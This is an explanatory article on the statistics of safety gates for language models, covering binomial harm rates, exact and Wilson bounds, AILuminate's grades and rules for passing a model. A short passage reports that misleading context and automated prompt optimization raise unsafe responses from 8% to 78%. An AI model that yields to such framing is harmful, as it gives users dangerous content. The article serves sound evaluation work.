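# Statistical confidence in deciding whether a model clears a harm-rate threshold

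## Deciding from a sample whether a model is under a harm limit

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, sometimes comply with requests that their developers want them to refuse. A developer planning to release a model, or a firm planning to buy one, may set a limit on how often this can happen, such as 1% of responses to requests for help with violent crime. A safety gate is a rule that turns test results for one such category of harm into a pass or a fail.

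To run a gate, a tester assembles n prompts that solicit the harmful content and sends each one to the model. The model samples its responses randomly, so the same prompt can produce different text on a second run. A judge, either a person or another model, labels each response harmful or harmless under a written standard. The tester counts the harmful responses, k, and applies a rule chosen beforehand to k out of n.

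The limit applies to the harm rate, p, over all the prompts of that kind that the model might receive. The tester can't observe p and has only k/n, the rate in one finite sample, so some models over the limit will pass and some under it will fail. The tester can use probability theory to calculate the risk of each error once they have defined exactly what p measures.

### What the harm rate measures

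The harm rate is the probability that a model's response is labeled harmful under a stated scoring rule when a tester draws the prompt from a stated population and samples the response under stated settings. Changing the prompt population, the settings, or the scoring rule can change the harm rate even if the model stays the same. AILuminate, a public safety benchmark from the nonprofit industry association MLCommons, provides examples.

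MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* defines the system under test as a complete, fixed configuration of the language model, any safety filters, the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message) and the temperature (which controls how random the sampling is). Changing any of these in a way that affects how the system turns a prompt into a response makes it a different system, and can change its grade. In MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, Mistral Large 24.11 is graded Fair when tested through its ordinary programming interface and Good when output moderation is added.

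The prompts matter at least as much. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper on the benchmark's first version, describes prompts written as if by two imaginary users. One is naive and asks for harmful content outright. The other is more knowledgeable and adds a misleading context, such as a claim to be a safety researcher. Neither is an expert attacker, who would obtain a substantially higher rate of unsafe responses, according to the paper. In a preliminary study by the company PRISM Eval, also described there, fewer than five steps of automated optimization raised the effectiveness of prompts from 8% to 78%. A harm rate measured with plain requests therefore can't be used to estimate the rate under attack.

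AILuminate scores medical, legal, financial and electoral advice largely on whether the response carries a disclaimer, and judges do not assess whether the advice is true. A wrong answer with a disclaimer can therefore count as harmless, while a sound answer without one counts as harmful. Scoring the same responses for accuracy would give a different harm rate p.

### The binomial model

Suppose the tester draws n prompts independently and at random from the population, samples one response to each, and labels it. Each trial then resembles the toss of a biased coin that comes up "harmful" with probability p. The count of harmful responses follows the binomial distribution:

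P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The last two factors give the probability of one particular sequence of k harmful and n − k harmless responses. The factor in square brackets is the number of such sequences.

The formula assumes that each label takes one of two values and that the tester fixes n in advance instead of stopping when the count looks favourable. It also assumes that the trials are independent, which is doubtful when some prompts are rewordings of others. Finally, it assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. If the judge does make mistakes, p is the rate of harmful labels, which may differ from the rate of harmful responses.

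The formula allows for prompts that differ in how dangerous they are, including some that almost never elicit harm and others that almost always do. As long as the tester draws prompts at random, each trial has the same chance of a harmful response before the prompt is drawn, and that chance is the average over the population.

Confidence in the result depends on drawing the prompts at random. Rerunning a fixed set shows how much the model's responses vary, but not how much the count depends on which prompts were chosen. Suppose 2% of the prompts in a population always elicit harm and the rest never do. Fresh random samples of 200 will contain four bad prompts on average, but sometimes one and sometimes eight. If the tester instead reruns one sample that happens to contain four, the count will be four every time.

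NIST, the US standards agency, draws the same distinction for tests of ability, separating accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from "generalized accuracy", which is accuracy over the larger population the questions came from. For GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, the confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the selection of questions. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A gate meant to limit harm on prompts outside the test set needs the generalized measure, with its wider confidence interval.

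### Two hundred prompts and a 1% limit

Suppose the limit, L, is 1% and the tester uses 200 prompts. The simplest rule is to pass the model if the observed rate is under 1%. Two harmful responses out of 200 is exactly 1%, so the model passes with zero or one and fails with two or more.

Consider a model whose true harm rate is 2%, twice the limit. It passes if all 200 responses are harmless, or if exactly one is harmful:

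P(k = 0) = 0.98²⁰⁰ = 0.0176

P(k = 1) = 200 × 0.02 × 0.98¹⁹⁹ = 0.0718

P(pass) = 0.0176 + 0.0718 = 0.0894

So a model at double the limit passes about 9% of the time. The same calculation for other harm rates gives the following probabilities.

| True harm rate | No harmful response | Exactly one | Model passes | Model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 81.9% | 16.4% | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| 0.5% | 36.7% | 36.9% | 73.6% | 26.4% |
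| 1% | 13.4% | 27.1% | 40.5% | 59.5% |
| 1.5% | 4.9% | 14.8% | 19.7% | 80.3% |
| 2% | 1.8% | 7.2% | 8.9% | 91.1% |
| 3% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

A false pass occurs when the gate passes a model whose harm rate is at or over the limit, and a false fail occurs when it fails a model under the limit. The model at 0.5% is at half the limit but still fails about 26% of the time. A false pass exposes users to a model that the gate should have stopped, while a false fail delays an acceptable model or sends its developers looking for a fault that isn't there.

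Statisticians usually cap the first risk, a false pass, and then reduce the second as far as they can. The cap, called the error level or alpha, is the highest false-pass probability the test is designed to allow, and 5% is a common choice. Because the chance of passing falls steadily as the harm rate rises, the model most likely to pass among all that should fail is the one exactly at the limit. Under the simple rule of comparing the observed rate directly with the limit, that model passes about 40% of the time, eight times what a 5% error level would permit.

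Power is the probability that a model with a given harm rate under the limit passes. Here it is 74% for a model with a harm rate of 0.5% and 98% for one with a rate of 0.1%. A tester who quotes a single figure for power is therefore assuming a particular harm rate.

A tester could tighten the rule to pass only models with no harmful responses, as in the table's second column. A model at the limit then passes 13% of the time, which is an improvement but still well above 5%, and the power at 0.5% drops from 74% to 37%. Because no rule based on a count can be stricter than zero, 200 prompts are too few to hold false passes to 5% at a limit of 1%. With n fixed, lowering one error rate raises the other, so reducing both requires more prompts.

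The 5% error level corresponds to 95% confidence. From k and n, a tester can compute an upper bound that is at or above the true harm rate in at least 95% of repeated tests. If the gate passes a model only when this bound is under the limit, a model at or over the limit can pass only when the bound falls below its true harm rate, which happens in at most 5% of tests.

The 95% describes how the procedure performs over many repetitions. It is not the probability that a model that passed is under the limit, because that also depends on which models developers submit. If they submit only models with a harm rate of 2%, which is over the limit, every pass is a false pass, whatever the error level.

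### AILuminate as a working gate

Ghosh and colleagues intend the top-level grade of the AILuminate benchmark to support yes-or-no decisions by nontechnical users, including whether to release or buy a system. The benchmark covers twelve hazard categories: violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons, hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property, sexual content and specialized advice.

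MLCommons bought the prompts from three suppliers, who spread them evenly over the hazards and the two imaginary users. A random draw from this pool produced a practice set for developers and an official set for grading, each with 12,000 prompts, 1,000 per hazard. The overall grade therefore rests on 12,000 responses and each hazard grade on 1,000. MLCommons keeps the official set private so that developers cannot tune their systems to it. The random draw fits the binomial model reasonably well if the suppliers' pool is treated as the population. However, it does not make the pool representative of real users, and the guidelines allowed suppliers to write some prompts as variants of others, which makes the assumption of independence less plausible.

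The score is the percentage of responses that the automatic evaluator labels as violating the standard. Excellent, the only grade defined by an absolute limit on the harm rate, requires a score under 0.1%. The other four grades compare the system's score with a reference score, which MLCommons derives from the two best-scoring open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Very Good means at most half the reference score, Good less than 1.5 times, Fair less than three times, and Poor three times or more.

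The Excellent threshold is also far stricter than the one for Very Good, the next grade down. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a draft companion that tests resistance to adversarial prompts, gives the boundaries between grades as 0.1%, 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3%, so a system could produce violating responses at 77 times the Excellent goal and still be Very Good. No system in the published results of either benchmark has earned Excellent for safety. Of the 15 systems graded on version 1.0, four were Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor; the draft companion covered 39 systems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* described several frontier models as Very Good or Good under standard use.

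Newer versions of AILuminate have changed the languages and the evaluator more than the design. Version 1.1 added French in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). Version 1.0 used an ensemble of evaluator models, but a single deterministic evaluator has done the labelling since version 1.2, according to Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026). The MLCommons benchmark page still lists twelve hazards, 12,000 private prompts, five grades and the 0.1% goal.

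Ghosh and colleagues name three sources of error: the choice of prompts, the variation in a system's responses to the same prompt, and mistakes by the evaluator. They compute an error band only for the evaluator's mistakes, which they believe are the largest source, and caution that this band alone can span several grades. They base the grade on the raw percentage. According to the appendix, MLCommons used statistical analysis to calibrate the number of prompts, but the grading section contains no calculation of how often chance would put a system in the wrong grade.

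The paper's grading table sets the cut-off for Excellent at 0.1% or less, while its text sets it at less than 0.1%. On 12,000 prompts, 0.1% is twelve responses, so the wording affects the grade only when a system has exactly twelve violations. If the trials are independent and the evaluator is correct, a system whose true rate is exactly 0.1% earns Excellent in about 46% of tests under the stricter wording and 58% under the looser. A system at 0.2% almost never does. With this many prompts, the overall grade separates those two systems well, although a system at the boundary has only a roughly even chance of earning Excellent.

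For the hazard grades, the exact wording of the limit matters. In a category of 1,000 prompts, 0.1% is one response, so a limit of "at most 0.1%" allows one violation, while "less than 0.1%" allows none.

| True rate in the category | Excellent if none allowed | Excellent if one allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 61% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 37% | 74% |
| 0.2% | 14% | 41% |

A system whose harm rate is twice the goal earns the top grade in one in seven tests under the stricter wording and two in five under the looser wording. Under the stricter wording, a system with half the goal rate fails to earn that grade 39% of the time.

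## Confidence bounds when harms are rare or absent

Suppose none of a system's 1,000 responses in one AILuminate category violates the standard. The observed harm rate is 0%, but the true rate may be higher, so the tester needs an upper bound to decide whether the system passes. The formula most people learn for this stops working when there are few violations, as there usually are with a well-trained model.

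### Why the textbook interval collapses

The textbook 95% confidence interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

where p̂ is the observed rate, k/n. The square root is the standard error, which measures how far an observed rate typically falls from the true one. The multiplier 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve that the average of many independent trials approaches as their number grows. Statisticians call this the Wald interval.

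The correct standard error depends on the true harm rate, p. The tester doesn't know p, so the formula uses the observed rate, p̂, instead. If the tester observes no harms (k = 0), then p̂ and the standard error are both zero, and the confidence interval runs from 0% to 0% regardless of the number of prompts.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compute textbook intervals, which use the normal approximation justified by the central limit theorem (CLT), for a real benchmark of 20 tool-use questions. Some of the intervals shrink to a single point, and others extend past 0% or 100%. Under the textbook formula, the lower end of a 95% interval is negative whenever a test of 14 or more prompts yields one, two or three harmful responses.

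A gate that compares the upper end of this interval with a limit will pass any model that produces no harmful responses during the test, however few prompts the test has. If the limit is 1%, a model with a true harm rate of exactly 1% has a 37% chance of producing no harmful responses to 100 prompts, so it passes at least that often. With ten prompts, the chance of producing none is 90%.

The bootstrap, a popular alternative, has the same defect. The tester draws many new samples from the observed responses, with replacement, and uses the spread of their harm rates as the interval. If all the observed responses are harmless, every new sample has a harm rate of zero, and the interval again has zero width.

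### The exact bound

In a better method, the tester takes each possible value of the true rate and calculates the probability of seeing as few harmful responses as the test found. The tester rules out any rate for which this probability is under 5%. The upper bound is the rate at which the probability equals 5%.

Take one harmful response out of 200. A model with a harm rate of 2% would have one or none in 8.9% of tests, so the tester can't rule out 2%. At 3% the figure is 1.6%, which is low enough to rule it out. The boundary is at 2.35%, where the probability of one or none is exactly 5%. In general, the bound U is the solution of

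P(k or fewer harmful responses, if p = U) = α

where α is the error level and the left-hand side is a sum of binomial probabilities. This is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, named after the two statisticians who published the method in 1934. Statisticians call it exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself instead of a normal approximation.

The upper bound is at or above the true harm rate at least 95% of the time, whatever the rate and sample size. For a true rate p, the bound falls below p only when the count of harms is so low that a model with rate p would produce that count or a lower one less than 5% of the time. Together, these low counts have a probability of less than 5%. The proof requires no assumption about which rates are likely, but it does require independent trials, so correlated prompts call for a wider bound.

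With no harmful responses, the equation has a simple solution. The probability of n harmless responses in a row is (1 − U)ⁿ, and setting this equal to α gives

U = 1 − α^(1/n)

For 200 prompts and α = 5%, the bound is 1.49%, too high for a 1% limit.

For larger n, the formula is close to −ln(α)/n. Since −ln(0.05) is 2.996, the 95% bound after a run with no harmful responses is about 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. It is slightly conservative, giving 10% for 30 prompts when the exact bound is 9.5%. At 99% confidence, the numerator rises to 4.6.

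The table gives the exact one-sided 95% bounds for small counts.

| Prompts | 0 harmful | 1 harmful | 2 harmful | 3 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 4.66% | 6.16% | 7.57% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.95% | 1.25% | 1.54% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.63% | 0.77% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.047% | 0.063% | 0.078% |

When a test finds few harmful responses, the upper confidence bound on the harm rate is far above the observed rate. One harmful response in 1,000 gives an observed rate of 0.1%, but the bound is nearly five times as high. If the same count came from ten times as many prompts, the bound would be about a tenth as high.

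If a system has no violations in an AILuminate category of 1,000 prompts, that supports the claim that its rate there is under 0.30%, which is three times the 0.1% goal for Excellent. For the overall grade, with 12,000 prompts, a system would need six violations or fewer for the bound to fall under 0.1%, but the benchmark's rule allows eleven or twelve.

### One-sided and two-sided limits

Most statistical software reports a two-sided interval, and a 95% two-sided interval usually allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. A tester who compares the upper end with the limit is therefore using an error level of 2.5%, not 5%. If n prompts produce no harms, the exact upper bound is then about 3.7/n instead of 3/n, or 0.37% instead of 0.30% for 1,000 prompts.

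Either choice is defensible, but the tester should make it deliberately, before seeing the results. If the software offers only two-sided intervals, the tester can get a one-sided 95% upper bound by requesting a 90% interval and ignoring the lower end.

Researchers judge a confidence interval mainly by its coverage, the share of repeated tests in which it contains the true rate. For a two-sided interval, coverage counts misses below and above the true rate equally, but only an interval that lies entirely below the true rate can cause a gate to pass a model that it should fail.

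### Wilson and Bayesian bounds

The Wilson interval repairs the textbook formula by calculating the standard error from each candidate rate instead of from the observed one. It contains every p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where z is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval and 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, whose larger solution is the upper bound:

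U = [p̂ + z²/2n + z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With k = 0, the Wilson upper bound reduces to z²/(n + z²), which is greater than zero, as it should be. For 200 prompts with no harmful responses, the one-sided 95% bound is 1.33%, below the exact bound of 1.49%. Wilson's method still relies on the normal approximation, which is poor when the expected number of harmful responses is close to zero.

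A Bayesian bound starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the tester believes about the harm rate before the test. The usual choice is a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, whose density at harm rate p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). After k harmful responses in n trials, the updated distribution is also a Beta, with parameters a + k and b + n − k. The 95% upper bound is the rate that has 95% of the updated probability below it.

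Setting a = b = 1 gives a uniform prior, which treats all harm rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The resulting upper bound equals the exact bound for the same k in n + 1 trials, so the uniform prior has the same effect as adding one harmless response to the data. This makes almost no difference in a test of several hundred prompts.

The Jeffreys prior, with a = b = ½, has a much larger effect because it puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%. After a clean run of 200 prompts, the one-sided 95% Jeffreys bound is 0.95%, so a gate with a 1% limit would pass the model. But a model with a true harm rate of exactly 1% has a clean run of 200 in 13% of tests, far more than the 5% expected from a 95% bound.

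A tester with a favourable opinion of the model could go further and choose a Beta(1, 100) prior, whose average harm rate of about 1% might seem modest if the model's predecessor scored well. Combining this prior with a clean run of 200 gives a bound of 0.99%, the same as the exact bound for a clean run of 300, and the model passes. The prior has the same effect as adding 100 harmless responses that nobody observed. This might be reasonable if the evidence about the predecessor applies to the new model, but further training can change how a model responds to harmful requests. Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors for a similar reason, noting that reliable prior information is usually unavailable and that a subjective prior can introduce bias.

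If the prior is right, there is a 95% probability that the model's harm rate is below the Bayesian bound. The exact method can't support such a statement. But a gate meant to limit false passes to 5% for every model at or over the limit needs a guarantee about repeated tests.

### What simulations have found

Recent work on AI evaluation generally favours Wilson or Bayesian intervals over Clopper-Pearson. In their main experiment, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). With 100 questions, textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less often than their stated coverage, while Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior came close to theirs even in the smaller datasets.

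They recommend either of those two, and describe Clopper-Pearson as overly conservative, meaning that it produces wider intervals than its stated confidence requires.

Drawing the simulated rates uniformly between 0 and 1 suits a benchmark of ability, where a model's accuracy might be anything, but it is less informative for a harm gate. Only about one in 100 of those rates will be under 1%, so a method's performance near zero barely affects its average. The design also favours the Bayesian method, because the rates come from the distribution that the method assumes, and a correct Bayesian calculation must then achieve its stated coverage on average.

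Bowyer and colleagues address this second problem with further experiments in which the prior doesn't match the distribution of true rates. They draw rates from narrower distributions, one of them centred near 17%, and also fix the success rate at 50%, 80% or 95%. By symmetry, a 95% success rate tests the same behaviour as a 5% failure rate, which is still five times a limit of 1%.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulates rates closer to zero. The paper introduces evalstats, a software package that chooses statistical methods for small AI evaluations, using defaults based on simulations. For yes-or-no data, Arawjo simulated 2,000 datasets for each combination of true pass rate and test size, with twelve rates between 2% and 98% and tests of up to 100 items. The results for two-sided 95% intervals include the worst coverage for any one combination,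 which an average can hide.

| Interval | Average coverage | Worst coverage | Average width (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook (Wald) | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.2 |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 18.3 |
| Bayesian, independent data | 94.9% | 81.0% | 20.9 |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20.2 |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 |

The 16.6% figure is about what the zero-width problem would produce. With ten items and a true rate of 2%, the count is zero in 82% of tests. In each of those tests the textbook interval has zero width and misses the true rate, so it can contain the true rate in at most 18% of tests.

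Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results, treating the full benchmark score as the true value. Coverage averaged 95.8% for Wilson, 97.5% for Clopper-Pearson and 90.6% for the textbook interval.

Wilson and Jeffreys had the best scores on a measure that combines width with coverage, and Arawjo recommends Wilson for a single rate because the paper favors non-Bayesian methods. On these figures, Clopper-Pearson was the only interval whose coverage never fell below 95%, but it was about 10% wider than Wilson. A researcher summarizing many results might well prefer the narrower interval, while someone deciding whether a model clears a threshold has more reason to look at the column for worst coverage.

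A third study, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026), also found that the textbook and simple bootstrap intervals are the least accurate and that Wilson and Clopper-Pearson improve on them. Anglin simulated samples of 10 to 250 with true rates from 50% to 95%, so the equivalent failure rates again go no lower than 5%.

### Do these preferences hold for a low harm limit?

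None of the three studies tested one-sided bounds at harm rates of 1% or less. The binomial formula gives the error probabilities at these rates directly, so no simulation is needed.

Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts and the limit is just above the bound that a given method produces for a clean run, meaning one with no harmful responses. The gate then passes a model only if its run is clean. The highest false-pass probability that the method permits in this case is the probability that a model whose true harm rate equals the limit gives 1,000 harmless responses. The same reasoning applies when the gate tolerates one harmful response. The results below are for one-sided bounds with a stated confidence of 95%.

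| Method | Bound, 0 harmful | Highest false-pass probability | Bound, 1 harmful | Highest false-pass probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.30% | 5.0% | 0.47% | 5.0% |
| Uniform prior | 0.30% | 5.0% | 0.47% | 5.0% |
| Wilson | 0.27% | 6.7% | 0.45% | 6.2% |
| Jeffreys | 0.19% | 14.7% | 0.39% | 9.9% |
| Textbook (Wald) | 0% | up to 100% | 0.26% | 26% |

Bowyer and colleagues' advice therefore holds for a uniform prior, whose upper bound nearly matches Clopper-Pearson's at low rates. Wilson's error rate is modestly above the 5% level. Jeffreys's is nearly three times that level after a run with no observed harms, even though its average coverage in Arawjo's simulations was slightly above 95%.

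Wilson's performance also depends on the confidence level. At a one-sided 90%, the highest false-pass probability after a clean run is about 19%, almost twice the stated 10%. At a one-sided 97.5%, which is the upper end of an ordinary two-sided 95% interval, it is 2.1%, slightly below the stated 2.5%. At these counts, a tester can therefore safely compare the upper end of a standard two-sided 95% Wilson interval with the limit, but switching to a one-sided 95% bound to gain power puts the highest false-pass probability slightly above the stated 5%.

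Two-sided coverage can also make a method look worse than it is for this purpose. With 1,000 prompts and a true harm rate of 0.017%, a two-sided 95% Wilson interval contains the true rate only 84% of the time. It misses whenever at least one response is harmful, because even the interval for one harmful response, 0.018% to 0.56%, starts just above the true rate. These misses can't cause a false pass because the interval is too high. The 81% worst-case figure for the Bayesian interval in Arawjo's table probably has the same explanation. With a uniform prior, ten items and a true rate of 2%, a single success gives an interval starting at 2.3%.

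### When a gate should want the conservative bound

Clopper-Pearson is conservative because the number of harmful responses must be a whole number. With 400 prompts and a limit of 1%, the exact upper bound is below the limit if no responses are harmful and above it if one is. A model whose true harm rate is 1% therefore passes only if it produces no harmful responses, which happens 1.8% of the time. Allowing one harmful response would raise its chance of passing to about 9%. No cutoff gives exactly 5%, so the exact method uses the stricter one to keep the chance below 5%.

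The chance of a miss rises and falls in the same way as the true rate changes. With 1,000 prompts, the bound is never below 0.299%, so it can't miss a lower rate. At a true rate just above 0.299%, it misses in 5% of tests. The chance of a miss then falls to 0.9% as the true rate approaches 0.473%, where it jumps back to 5% because a count of one also becomes a miss. Critics of the method object that the average is well under 5%.

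The Wilson and Jeffreys methods bring the average error rate closer to the stated level by allowing the error rate to exceed that level at some true harm rates. This is a sensible trade for describing the results of many models across many tests, since the errors roughly balance out. But a release decision concerns one model with one harm rate. If the error rate exceeds the stated level at that harm rate, good coverage at other harm rates does not protect the model's users.

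A developer who chooses the number of prompts can also benefit from the peaks in the actual error level, intentionally or not. With a 1% limit, a run with no harms passes under a one-sided 95% Wilson bound from 268 prompts upward, while the exact bound requires 299. If the developer picks 268, the nominal error level is 5% but the actual one is 6.8%. The exact guarantee requires only 31 more prompts here, which is trivial if software generates and labels the responses, but not if experts must write each prompt and judge each answer.

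The case for Clopper-Pearson is therefore strongest when the tester has promised a fixed error level and the expected counts are low. When a test produces dozens of harmful responses, the Clopper-Pearson, Wilson and Jeffreys bounds are close together, so the choice matters less. Clopper-Pearson doesn't correct for unrepresentative prompts or an unreliable judge. Its extra width comes from the counts being whole numbers and isn't a margin for those errors.

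### What official guidance asks for

Under official guidance, evaluators should report uncertainty with their results, but they get little advice on counts near zero. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the January 30, 2026 initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for developers, deployers and outside evaluators. According to Arawjo, the draft calls for confidence intervals but doesn't recommend methods for small samples. An evaluator who observed no harms could apparently follow that guidance by reporting a textbook interval of zero width.

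NIST's statistical work on evaluation also focuses on tests of ability. To show how its preferred statistical models quantify uncertainty, NIST used results from 22 frontier language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. None of these benchmarks measures how often a model complies with harmful requests.

Guidance published in July 2026 by NAAIMES (2026), an international network concerned with AI evaluation, explicitly excludes safeguard and red-team testing, in which testers probe a system for vulnerabilities. It also excludes automated refusal tests and the interpretation of results, so a developer will need to look elsewhere for a rule to decide whether a count of harmful responses is low enough for release.

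Published research often falls short of the guidance. Arawjo cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics. Anglin informally searched psychology articles that used language models as classifiers and found that fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty for the classifiers' performance.

A harm rate reported as a percentage is particularly hard to use without a count. A reported rate of 0.0% could mean no harmful responses in 100, which is compatible with a true rate of almost 3%. It could also mean four in 10,000, rounded to one decimal place, which gives an exact 95% upper bound of 0.09%. Readers given k and n can calculate their preferred bound at the confidence level their decision requires. If the developer reports a bound instead, readers also need to know the method, the confidence level and whether the bound is one-sided.

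## Showing a rate is below the limit versus not showing it is above

A tester who has computed a confidence bound still needs a rule for deciding whether the model passes. A developer might report that tests showed its model's harm rate to be below the limit, that no test showed it to be above the limit, or only that the measured rate was below the limit. These statements sound alike, but each corresponds to a different rule, and a model can pass under one rule and fail under another.

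### Three rules

A hypothesis test applies the reasoning behind the exact bound to one claim about the harm rate, called the null hypothesis. The tester either rejects the claim at the chosen error level or fails to reject it, which means only that the data haven't ruled it out.

The proof-of-safety rule takes "p is at or over L" as the null hypothesis and passes a model only if the data reject it. This is the same as requiring the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on p to be under L. The rule limits the chance of passing a model whose rate is at or over L to at most 5%, but it doesn't limit the chance of failing a model whose rate is under L. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines certification of a language model this way.

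Under the proof-of-breach rule, the null hypothesis is that the true harm rate p is at or under the limit L, and a model passes unless the data reject it. This means the model passes if the 95% lower bound on p is at or under L. That bound is the harm rate at which the probability of seeing k or more harmful responses is 5%. The rule keeps the chance of failing a model that meets the limit to at most 5%, but it does not cap the chance of passing one that exceeds it.

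The observed-rate rule passes a model if k/n is below L. It has no chosen error level and controls neither type of error. If n × L is a whole number, the rule gives the same verdicts as a proof-of-safety test with a 50% error level, which only requires the 50% upper bound to be below L.

Engineers who check products against specifications have long had names for these rules. JCGM (2012), an international committee that writes guides on measurement, calls them guarded acceptance, guarded rejection and simple acceptance. The guard is a margin between the legal limit and the measured value at which the inspector changes the verdict. Guarded acceptance puts the margin on the safe side of the limit, guarded rejection puts it on the other side, and simple acceptance has none. JCGM's percentages are probabilities that a particular item conforms, given its measurement, not error rates over repeated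 tests, but the cutoffs move in the same directions.

### One case under all three

This example uses a limit of 0.1% and 12,000 prompts, both borrowed from AILuminate's overall grade. It does not describe MLCommons' procedure, since Ghosh and colleagues convert the raw percentage into a grade without testing either hypothesis.

The proof-of-safety rule passes a model with at most six harmful responses, the cutoff that the exact upper bound gave earlier. The observed-rate rule passes a model with at most 11. The proof-of-breach rule passes a model with at most 18, because a model whose harm rate is exactly 0.1% produces 19 or more harmful responses in 3.7% of tests and 18 or more in 6.3%.

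The exact binomial formula gives these chances of passing:

| True harm rate | Proof of safety (at most 6) | Observed rate (at most 11) | Proof of breach (at most 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025% | 96.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05% | 60.6% | 98.0% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 4.6% | 46.2% | 96.3% |
| 0.15% | 0.1% | 5.5% | 56.2% |
| 0.2% | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 12.8% |

A model with a harm rate of 0.15%, one and a half times the limit, passes more than half the time if the tester has to prove a breach, but only about once in a thousand tests if the developer has to prove safety. The stricter rule also fails models that are under the limit. A model at 0.05%, half the limit, fails about 39% of the time, and one at 0.09% fails 91% of the time.

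The rules also differ in how low a harm rate a pass supports. Eighteen harmful responses in 12,000 give a 95% upper bound of 0.22%, so a pass under the proof-of-breach rule is good evidence only that the harm rate is under 0.22%, more than twice the limit. A pass under the observed-rate rule is good evidence that it is under 0.15%. A reader who sees "passed, limit 0.1%" and doesn't know the rule could be wrong about the supported harm rate by a factor of two.

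### Small tests and large tests

A test with no prompts can't reject any hypothesis, so the proof-of-breach rule passes every model and the proof-of-safety rule passes none. Tests with few prompts behave much the same way. In the next table, the limit stays at 0.1% and only the number of prompts changes.

| Prompts | Model at 0.2% passes under proof of breach | Model at 0.05% passes under proof of safety |
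|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 0% |
| 3,000 | 61% | 22% |
| 12,000 | 13% | 61% |
| 24,000 | 1% | 84% |

Under the proof-of-breach rule, a developer with a bad model does best by testing as little as the rules allow. Under the proof-of-safety rule, a developer with a good model gains from every large increase in the number of prompts, while a model at or over the limit never has more than a 5% chance of passing, however large the test. The observed-rate rule is also lenient on small tests. With 100 prompts, a single harmful response fails a model, yet the model with a 0.2% harm rate passes 82% of the time because it usually produces none.

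This distinction matters because public benchmarks are often small. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would give no harmful response to the 520 prompts of AdvBench in 59% of tests, and none to the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT in 73%. After such a result, the developer could truthfully say that the benchmark provided no evidence that the rate was over the limit.

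The statisticians Altman and Bland warned against this inference in the title "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which *Statistical significance and its critics* quotes as influential. The same article explains that a test may be unlikely to produce a significant result even when there is a real effect, so a rule that treats every non-significant result as support for the null hypothesis will often be wrong.

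The same problem arises in AI safety studies other than benchmarks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) collects public experiments on whether access to a language model makes people better at harmful tasks. In one by Anthropic, people drafting plans to acquire bioweapons scored 1.7 times as high with Claude Sonnet 4 as without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Another non-significant result came from a study of 24 participants, eight per condition. These studies compare groups of people rather than estimate a harm rate, but reading "not significant" as "safe" would still apply the proof-of-breach rule to a very small test.

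Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests for such results. In an equivalence test, the researcher sets the largest tolerable effect in advance and then tries to reject the hypothesis that the true effect is larger. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, recommends the same tests to biologists, along with confidence intervals, because a conventional p-value can provide evidence against a null hypothesis but never for it. The proof-of-safety rule is a one-sided version of an equivalence test, with L as the largest tolerable rate.

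Clean results can still be strong evidence. According to Kaur, a model with a harm rate of 1% gives no harmful response to 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, in only 0.5% of tests, so a clean run on AdvBench is good grounds for believing that the rate is under 1%. Finding no harm is informative when the test would very probably have found it if it were there, and the upper bound shows how high the harm rate would have to be for that to be true.

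### A verdict of "undecided"

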